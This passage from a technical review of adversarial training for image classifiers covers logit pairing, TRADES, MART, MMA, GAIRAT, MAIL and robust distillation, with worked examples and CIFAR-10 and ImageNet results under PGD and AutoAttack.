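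The main claim was that, on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, adding the pairing term to training on a mixture of clean and PGD-perturbed images raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. The gains elsewhere were smaller, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. On ImageNet, both training and testing used targeted attacks, which try to make the network output one particular wrong class. The test attacks took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each, so they could cover at most 20/255, barely more than the budget of 16/255.

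Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with more steps than the code's default of 20. Accuracy already fell significantly at 100 steps. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%. The original team accepted the result but replied that their published figure of 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. The test therefore shows that the released model is not robust. It doesn't disprove the published figure, but leaves it without support.

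Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. Pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. The attack needed more steps than on an ordinary network but still succeeded, a pattern that convergence checks are meant to catch. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) extends the criticism to logit pairing methods in general.

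Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two departures from the min-max problem. The loss includes clean images, and the training attack targets a randomly chosen class instead of maximising the loss on the correct one. Training on clean images can't explain the failure alone, because TRADES also does this. The targeted attack is a more plausible cause, since resisting attacks aimed at a random class is easier than resisting attacks that succeed with any misclassification.

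### How TRADES splits the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by counting errors. The robust error is 100% minus the true robust accuracy, and each image that adds to it falls into one of two groups. Either the classifier mislabels it before any attack, which makes it part of the natural error, or the classifier labels it correctly but a decision boundary lies within ε, which makes it part of the boundary error. Hence

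$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This identity is exact, so both errors follow from published clean and robust accuracies. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy for standard adversarial training, which gives a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. For TRADES they measured 84.92% and 53.08%, which gives a natural error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 31.84%. Out of every hundred images, TRADES mislabelled about two more when clean, but about eleven fewer were classified correctly when clean and mislabelled under attack. Both boundary errors are lower bounds.

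Lowering one of the two errors can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which x is a single number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between adjacent strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

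### From the split to a loss

Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. Take a classifier with two classes, labels y = ±1, and a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. A correctly labelled image adds to the boundary error only if some allowed x′ has a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Now choose a decreasing function φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as the logistic loss with logarithms to base 2. The average of the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is then at least as large as the boundary error, for any positive constant λ. The usual surrogate φ(f(x)y) controls the natural error, and the two together give the TRADES objective:

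$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The label appears only in the first term. The second needs nothing but the image, so it also works on unlabelled data.

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form on how far the robust error exceeds the best possible natural error. They also proved that no bound of this form can be better in general, because for some distributions and classifiers its two sides come arbitrarily close to equal. The bound can still be loose on real data. On a task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 3, the two sides differed by less than 0.007, which they took as evidence of tightness. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

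The step to ten or a thousand classes is a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with a multi-class loss and dropped a correction function from the theorem. In the form given by Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the penalty is a KL divergence:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

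CE is the cross-entropy, p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and β = 1/λ. The KL term is zero when the clean and perturbed predictions are identical. Increasing β gives more weight to agreement between them, relative to correct labels on clean images.

### The attack inside TRADES

The attack in line 2 now maximises the KL term instead of cross-entropy, so the two lines become:

```
2  ATTACK   δ = 0.001 · Gaussian noise
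            repeat K times:
                δ = δ + α · sign(gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) in δ)
                δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)
3  LOSS     L = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))
```

The attack must start from noise because at δ = 0 the two predictions agree, so the KL divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero and the attack would never move. Logit pairing, by contrast, uses different objectives for the attack and the penalty. Its attack optimises the perturbation to produce a target class, and the loss then penalises the difference in logits at that point, though the difference may be larger elsewhere in the box.

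In the two-pixel example, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.690 on the clean image and 0.622 on the perturbed one. The KL divergence is 0.00997. With β = 6 the loss is 0.371 + 6 × 0.00997 = 0.431.

The attack can also raise the score from 0.8 to 1.1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.00924. Both ends of the range are local maxima, and the initial noise determines which one the attack reaches. An attack on cross-entropy would never raise the score, because that makes the classifier more confident of the correct label, but TRADES penalises any change in the prediction, harmful or not.

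In this example, the KL penalty also shrinks both weights, which reduces ε‖w‖₁, the most by which an attacker can shift the score. With a learning rate of 1 and β = 6, the KL term alone would move the weights from (2, −1) to (1.970, −0.955). At the same learning rate, the clean cross-entropy alone would move them to (2.155, −0.938).

### The CIFAR-10 results before and after AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps and ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. With β = 6, it had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy fell only to 56.43% with 1,000 PGD steps. They compared it with a standard adversarially trained network, which had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels.

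AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. It reduced that of standard adversarial training by almost as much, so TRADES's lead stayed at nine points. On MNIST, TRADES dropped from 95.60% to 92.83%, still about four points above standard adversarial training.

Much of the nine-point lead came from a weak baseline, however. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared TRADES with a later PGD training recipe from Rice, Wong and Kolter's study of how robust accuracy falls late in training. On wide residual networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.69% for the PGD recipe and 53.40% for TRADES. This 1.7-point lead is a better estimate of the loss's own contribution.

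### What β buys and how to choose it

Zhang and colleagues varied β on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β up to 1 adds more than four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between β = 2 and β = 3, the gain and loss are about equal. From β = 3 to β = 5, the network loses 2.10 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.97 points of robust accuracy, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs.

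The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the network and the data. On the wide residual network, increasing β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.72 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.47 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by more than four points. A value of β copied from another paper is therefore only a starting point. Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10, and used 1 or 6 in their main experiments.

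Estimating how often attacks will happen helps in choosing β. If an attacker alters a share a of the images, overall accuracy is (1 − a) times the clean accuracy plus a times the robust accuracy. On the wide network, β = 6 gives higher overall accuracy than β = 1 once a exceeds about a third. On the ResNet-18, β = 5 gives higher overall accuracy than β = 3 only when a exceeds about two thirds. If an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary error, the practitioner can give the robust accuracy term more weight.

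The comparison needs a strong attack, run on validation images that are not used in the final test. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack as Zhang and colleagues ran it, the wide network had 84.03% accuracy with β = 1 and 81.24% with β = 6, so the weaker penalty seemed to give the more robust model. The order reversed under PGD, where accuracy was 49.14% with β = 1 and 56.61% with β = 6. The 84.03% is also the misleading TRADES figure in the survey by Bai and colleagues.

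### When the shared prediction is wrong

The KL term does not use the label, so it also rewards a network for making the same wrong prediction on the clean and perturbed inputs. Suppose the correct label in the two-pixel example were −1. The classifier would be wrong, with a clean cross-entropy of 1.171, but the penalty would still be 0.00997. The perturbation that maximises the penalty lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, towards the correct label. Reducing the penalty pushes the perturbed score back up, towards the wrong label.

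The cross-entropy on the clean image has the opposite effect, which is stronger in this example. But this term doesn't directly train the model to predict the correct label for the perturbed image, as standard adversarial training does. MART's extra weight on misclassified images is one response to this weakness.

### Where the KL gradient fades

Another criticism concerns how the KL divergence divides its work between the two predictions. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that it is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels, meaning labels that spread probability over several classes. The two forms have the same gradients. Write o and o′ for the clean and perturbed logits, and p and q for the corresponding probabilities:

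$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\big[(o_j-o_k)-(o'_j-o'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j\log q_j$$

Training treats the squared error's weights and the perturbed logits as constants, so the squared error changes only the clean logits. Training also holds p constant in the cross-entropy, so that term changes only the perturbed logits.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient on the clean score is p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.064, and the gradient on the perturbed score is q − p = −0.068, so the two are about equal in size. If the clean score is 8 and the perturbed score is 5, the gap between the scores is ten times as large, but p(1 − p) is only 0.0003, so the gradient on the clean score falls to 0.001.

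This is harmless when both predictions are correct by a wide margin. It matters more when the clean prediction is confident and the attack succeeds. With a clean score of 8 and a perturbed score of −2, the gradient is 0.003 on the clean score and −0.88 on the perturbed one. TRADES still learns from such an image, but almost entirely through its perturbed copy.

The problem is worse when p comes from a fixed teacher network, as in the distillation methods below. The squared error then has no effect, because its gradient goes only to the teacher, which isn't being trained. Cui and colleagues' improved KL loss makes two changes. It passes the squared error's gradient to the student's logits as well, so that the term always contributes. It also adds information pooled over each class, to make predictions within a class more consistent. They tested the loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet,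 for both adversarial training and distillation, and reported state-of-the-art results.

### When the prediction ought to change

A deeper objection is that a perfect classifier's predictions would vary inside the box. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 0.6 at x and 0.8 at a nearby x′. TRADES gives a classifier that reports exactly these probabilities a KL penalty of 0.105, but gives no penalty to one that reports 0.6 at both points and is therefore wrong at x′.

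Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy may come from this demand for local invariance. They propose local equivariance instead, in which the prediction changes as the true label distribution changes. Write P for the true distribution and p for the model's. The usual robust error compares the prediction at x′ with the truth at x. Their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) compares it with the truth at x′:

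$$\text{usual: } \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \qquad \text{SCORE: } \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

A model that matches the truth everywhere has a SCORE of zero and is also as accurate as possible, so the two aims no longer conflict. In the example with alternating strips, the classifier that follows the strips has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition but a SCORE of zero.

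Training can't compute P(x′), because nobody has labelled the perturbed image. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the KL divergence with variants of a distance metric D. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$D\big(P(x'),p(x')\big) \le D\big(P(x'),P(x)\big) + D\big(P(x),p(x')\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the weights, and training can lower the second using the original label. The same argument would fail for the KL divergence, which does not satisfy this inequality. Models trained this way ranked at the top of RobustBench under AutoAttack, but their rank also depends on the network and the training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

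The objection explains more of the trade-off if the true distribution changes quickly inside the box. Pang and colleagues give typical clean accuracies of 95% for standard training and 85% for adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, people usually see the same object before and after the attack, which suggests that the true probabilities barely change for most photographs. If so, the definition of robust error can explain only part of the ten-point gap, and the rest has another cause, such as too little data or too small a network.

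### Targets from a second network

TRADES compares the perturbed prediction with the same network's clean prediction, which may be poor, especially early in training. Another network can supply a better target. Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) trains a guide network g on clean images alongside the target network f. As Liu and colleagues write it, the two networks together minimise

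$$\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x),y\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error between logits. The guide learns from the labels, while the target learns to match the guide's clean-image outputs when given the perturbed images. The second term updates both networks, so the guide's outputs also move towards those the target can achieve. LBGAT keeps much of its robustness under AutoAttack even though logit pairing used the same kind of squared penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why logit pairing failed.

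Liu and colleagues noticed that the target became more robust when the guide was somewhat less accurate on clean images. Their own method, AdaGAT, adds a term that pulls the guide towards the target's perturbed output without changing the target. One version uses the squared error for this term and another uses its square root. They compared the methods on wide residual networks with a ResNet-18 as the guide. AutoAttack left these robust accuracies:

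| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.40% | 25.94% |
| LBGAT | 52.23% | 27.16% |
| AdaGAT, squared error | 53.59% | 27.69% |
| AdaGAT, square root | 53.87% | 27.79% |

On CIFAR-10, using a guide improves robustness little or not at all over TRADES. The best gain is under half a point, about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 images, and the comparison doesn't include the spread across training runs. The gain of almost two points on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. The tables leave out clean accuracy, so they don't show whether it fell as robustness rose.

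### Robust teachers and why they sometimes fail

Robust distillation uses a teacher that is already trained and adversarially robust, usually to help a smaller student network. Wang and colleagues describe TRADES as self-distillation, with one network as both teacher and student. Their overview of losses makes the family resemblance clear. In the table below, S is the student, T the teacher and x′ the perturbed image, and temperature settings are left out:

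| Method | Loss that trains the student | Loss that the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | CE(S(x), y) + β KL(S(x′), S(x)) | KL(S(x′), S(x)) |
| ARD | (1 − α) CE(S(x), y) + α KL(S(x′), T(x)) | CE(S(x′), y) |
| RSLAD | (1 − α) KL(S(x), T(x)) + α KL(S(x′), T(x)) | KL(S(x′), T(x)) |
| IAD | c KL(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − c) KL(S(x′), S(x)) | CE(S(x′), y) |

ARD keeps the true label for clean images, while RSLAD replaces it with the teacher's probabilities throughout. In IAD, c is a power of the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label on the perturbed image, so the student relies on the teacher where the teacher is right and on its own clean prediction elsewhere. This partly answers the objection about copying wrong predictions, as long as the student's own prediction is sound.

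A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with four teachers of increasing size and found that the largest teachers were not the most useful, which they attribute to the gap in capacity between teacher and student. Their method, MMARD, compares student and teacher on the same perturbed image. It also trains the student to match how the teacher's clean and perturbed predictions lie relative to the true label.

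Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each network at its peak robust accuracy. Of the 50,000 training images, all 60 networks failed on 8,979 for MobileNet-V2 (a small network), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a wide residual network. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable for the architecture. Larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones could not, so faulty images can't be the main reason for the failures.

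Their theory considers how a teacher affects training on such images. In the two-class case, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is the student's probability for the correct label minus the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a perturbed image a score of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.269 for the correct label. With a fully confident teacher, the gradient is −0.731, and training keeps raising the score until the student is confident too. With an undecided teacher, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the gradient is −0.231, and training stops raising the score once the student is undecided as well. If the student can't represent the feature that makes the teacher confident, it can match the confident teacher only by memorising noise in that image.

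Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two robust features. The student's robust error on new learnable images tends to zero with an uncertain teacher but stays at about one half or more with a confident one. The setting is artificial because the proof assumes the student's limitation and restricts the training attack to the part of the image that carries the signal, so the experiments on real images are important. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, students of a confident teacher and networks under standard adversarial training lost robustness on test images, while students of an uncertain teacher stayed stable.

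Lee and Chung then compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, on unlearnable images. One teacher scored 0.059, which is close to certainty. The other scored 1.882, about as uncertain as an even choice among six or seven classes. The figures are averages over the five methods at the end of training:

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Fall from peak robust accuracy |
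|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| High entropy | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher made a ten-point difference, whereas the best and worst distillation methods differed by four to six points under the same teacher. Part of the difference between teachers would disappear if each student's training stopped at its peak. Under 20-step PGD, adding each student's drop from its peak back to its final accuracy narrows the gap from 12.5 points to roughly six. The two teachers also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy was the cause. Results from a wider set of public models support the entropy explanation, because students' robustness rose with the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images and fell as the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy rose.

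The check takes little enough compute to run before distillation. A practitioner trains one network with standard adversarial training, keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, and collects the training images it misclassifies. Each candidate teacher then classifies these images under a ten-step PGD attack. Among reasonably robust teachers, the one with the highest average entropy is the best first choice. A teacher that gave near-uniform predictions on every image would also score highly, so the criterion can't replace testing the teacher's accuracy.

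## Changing the objective: weighting images and enlarging margins

Standard adversarial training and TRADES both average their loss over the training set, so every image counts equally. Several methods drop this rule because networks large enough to fit CIFAR-10 perfectly under ordinary training cannot fit its perturbed images. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained networks of several sizes for 100 epochs, and the error on perturbed training images stayed well above zero. Adding many more parameters lowered the error only modestly, while slightly increasing ε raised it a lot. They argue that a network with too little capacity should use it on images near the decision boundary, since an attack can easily push them across, rather than on images that are already safe.

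Limited capacity could also justify the opposite choice. If a network cannot learn an image robustly, as with the unlearnable images that Lee and Chung identified, extra weight on that image wastes capacity that the network could have used for easier images. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### MART and misclassified images

Strictly speaking, an image that the network already gets wrong has no adversarial example, yet standard adversarial training attacks it like any other. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much such images matter. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. It misclassified 13% of the clean training images, and they drew an equally large set from the images it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, each time treating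 one of the two sets differently, and measured robust accuracy on test images:

| Change during retraining | Applied to the misclassified set | Applied to the correctly classified set |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on these images | Large fall | Slight fall |
| FGSM in place of PGD | Almost no change | Fall |
| KL term added to the loss | Large rise | Smaller rise |

For misclassified images, then, the strength of the attack matters little and the loss matters a great deal. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) keeps the usual cross-entropy attack and changes only line 3 of the loop. With x′ for the perturbed image, its loss is

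$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)$$

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class to ordinary cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, cross-entropy is 0.693 however the other half is divided. The added penalty is 0.288 if two wrong classes have 0.25 each, but 0.511 if one has 0.4 and the other 0.1, because the network is then closer to a mistake.

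The factor 1 − p_y(x) is a gradual version of a yes-or-no test for whether the network misclassifies the clean image. In the two-pixel example, the correct label has probability 0.690 on the clean image, so the factor is 0.310. With only two classes, the two parts of the boosted cross-entropy are equal, at 0.474 each. With λ = 5, the loss is 0.948 + 5 × 0.00997 × 0.310 = 0.964.

If the correct label were −1, the factor would be 0.690. The attack would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.1, making the prediction more wrong, and the KL term would pull the perturbed prediction back towards the clean one, which is less wrong. Because its attack uses the correct label, MART avoids the pull towards the wrong label that TRADES has in this example.

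On CIFAR-10, Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 55.57% accuracy for MART under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.55% for standard adversarial training and 50.25% for TRADES. Removing the KL term or its weight lowered robustness, as did replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. MART also passed several standard checks for gradient masking, including a test with an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

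Two later comparisons under AutoAttack give opposite results on whether MART beats standard adversarial training. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports 48.40% accuracy for MART and 44.90% for standard adversarial training with a ResNet-18. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports 46.9% for MART and 48.0% for standard adversarial training with a close variant of that network. MART's figure differs by 1.5 points between the studies and the baseline's by 3.1, so most of the disagreement comes from how well each team trained the baseline. It is therefore doubtful that MART beats a well-tuned baseline on CIFAR-10.

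### MMA and a budget for each image

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) tries to move the decision boundary away from each image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin d(x, y) in input distance, as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; c\sum_{\text{misclassified}} \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_j),y_j\big)$$

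The cap d_max ends the pressure on an image once its margin is large enough, and the constant c balances the two sums.

A deep network has no formula for the margin d, and Danskin's theorem does not apply because the set of successful perturbations depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues proved that a small enough gradient step to lower the loss at the shortest successful perturbation increases the margin, if that perturbation is unique. This perturbation puts the image exactly on the decision boundary. Once training lowers the loss there, the network classifies that point correctly, so the boundary must lie further out.

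In the two-pixel example, the margin is 0.267, and the shortest successful perturbation changes the image to (0.233, 0.467), where the score is zero. The gradient of the logistic loss at that point is (−0.117, −0.233). One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights from (2, −1) to (2.117, −0.767). The clean score rises to 0.905, the sum of the absolute weights falls to 2.883, and the margin grows to 0.314.

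For a deep network, MMA approximates the shortest perturbation separately for each correctly classified image:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored for this image at its last visit.
2. Search along the resulting direction, by repeated halving, for the distance at which the prediction becomes wrong.
3. Store that distance as the image's next budget.
4. If it is below d_max, include the image at that point in the cross-entropy loss.

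The objective therefore determines the budget, whereas other methods set it directly with a schedule or a vulnerability score. Misclassified images contribute only their clean cross-entropy. For correctly classified images, Ding and colleagues also added clean cross-entropy, weighting it one third and the loss on the perturbed images two thirds. Without this clean term, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the decision boundary.

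Their analysis also shows that when the fixed budget ε is smaller than an image's margin, standard adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin. When ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. They measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under the l2 norm, which measures the overall length of the perturbation. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% for MMA.

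Under many PGD attacks, including attacks transferred from other models, MMA did best at large l∞ budgets:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 4.69% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 8.34% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 10.16% |

AutoAttack gives a much less favourable result for MMA at the usual budget of 8/255. Kanai and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 37.2% and a clean accuracy of 85.5% for MMA, compared with 48.0% and 81.6% for standard adversarial training. Some of the lost robustness may come from a trade-off with clean accuracy, but that cannot explain why different attacks give different results on the same network, as they did on the MMA model that Yu and colleagues tested. MMA also leaves misclassified images unperturbed, which was the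 most harmful change in the MART experiment.

### GAIRAT counts the steps to a mistake

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, keeps the standard attack and multiplies each image's cross-entropy by a weight. It estimates the distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly. If the attack has K steps, the weight is

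$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

Training then divides each weight by the sum over the minibatch. The constant λ here shifts the curve and has nothing to do with MART's λ. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the formula gives these weights:

| Steps survived, κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before division | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

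GAIRAT gives an image that the network misclassifies before the attack about 22,000 times as much weight as one that stays correctly classified through all ten attack steps. The two-pixel image would stay correctly classified, because it is 0.267 from the decision boundary and the attack budget is 0.1, so GAIRAT would practically remove it from training.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues add explicit weights even though cross-entropy already gives hard images a larger loss. They argue that a network trained on the highest-loss perturbations learns to prevent high losses, after which the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones. They call this the blocking effect. They use equal weights for the first 30 of 100 epochs because an image's distance to a poorly trained boundary is an unreliable measure of its importance.

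With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.17 points. Under a harder version of PGD, with five restarts of 40 steps, the gain was 4.33 points. According to the paper's conclusion, GAIRAT does not do equally well against every attack.

### The gain disappears under a rescaled attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one change to PGD. They multiplied the network's logits by 10 before softmax while the attack computed its gradient. This leaves the network's decisions alone and changes only the direction of the search. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, because the original model had also used extra images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

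| Training | Original logits (published figures) | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Rescaling weakened the attack on the other two networks, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by almost ten points, to below the lowest accuracy for standard adversarial training. Checking convergence by running more steps would not have exposed this gradient masking, since 200 small PGD steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

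Tests with AutoAttack confirmed the reversal. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, GAIRAT beat standard adversarial training by 5.9 points under 100-step PGD but trailed it by 11.6 points under AutoAttack.

### How small weights mislead the attack

Training with cross-entropy normally keeps raising the correct class's score even after the network classifies an image correctly. If the image's weight is near zero, it has little effect on training, and its class scores can stay close together. Hitaj and colleagues suggest that the attack then lacks a useful gradient, which rescaling the scores restores.

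The three-class scores used earlier, (3, 2, 0), show how this can happen. With the first class correct, an attack on cross-entropy raises the second score with a strength of 0.259 and the third with only 0.035, so it mainly raises the score of the closest rival. If the scores are (0.3, 0.2, 0), the decision is the same but the strengths become 0.342 and 0.280. The attack now pushes the distant class almost as hard as the close one, and a network with ten classes has eight distant classes that can pull the attack away from the closest rival. Multiplying the scores by 10 restores the original strengths. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so this change of direction probably matters more than the gradient's size.

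The PGD figure was too high because GAIRAT misled the attack, but this does not explain why GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training. To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues measured the logit margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong one, on perturbed training images. After standard adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one much larger. After training with importance-based methods, including GAIRAT, they formed a single sharp peak near zero. These methods had reduced the margins of easy images without increasing those of hard ones.

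Small margins alone prove nothing, because they depend on the scale of the scores. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with the most that a perturbation could shift the scores. If L_k bounds how fast the score of class k can change per unit of l∞ distance, an image is certainly safe when

$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x) \;\ge\; \big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)\,\varepsilon$$

Rescaling affects both sides equally. The true bounds are too hard to compute for a deep network, so the team estimated them from gradient sizes at each image, which means the result is not guaranteed. By this estimate, most of the importance-based methods left more images at risk than standard adversarial training did.

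### MAIL replaces the step count with a probability margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues blamed GAIRAT's weakness on its use of step counts to measure distance. A step count depends on the attack's path. In one of their examples, 50 steps of PGD failed to fool the network, while a version with momentum and an adaptive step size succeeded at step 15. The count also takes only a few values, so truly safe images get the same maximum count as images on which a better attack would have succeeded.

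Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the probability margin on the perturbed image, which varies continuously:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y(x')-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x'), \qquad w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-b)\big)$$

The margin runs from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer, and is 0.245 in the two-pixel example. The constant γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the margin grows, and b sets the margin around which it falls. One version, MAIL-AT, applies the weight to the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training. Another, MAIL-TRADES, applies it to the KL term of TRADES and leaves the clean cross-entropy unweighted.

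A better measure of distance removed most of GAIRAT's deficit but did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. With a ResNet-18, MAIL-AT reached 55.25% under PGD and 44.22% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.91% and 44.90% for standard adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues reported a worse result for MAIL, 39.6% compared with 48.0%.

MAIL-TRADES held up better. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.60%, compared with 48.10% for plain TRADES. This may be because it weights images less unevenly and its clean term still trains the scores of every image. MAIL-AT uses γ = 10 and b = −0.5, so a confident mistake can weigh over three million times as much as a confident correct answer, while MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and b = 0, which limits the ratio to about seven. However, MAIL-TRADES lost 2.16 points of clean accuracy, and on a wide residual network its gain under AutoAttack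 shrank to half a point. A larger β in plain TRADES might improve robustness as much.

### Other ways to choose the weights

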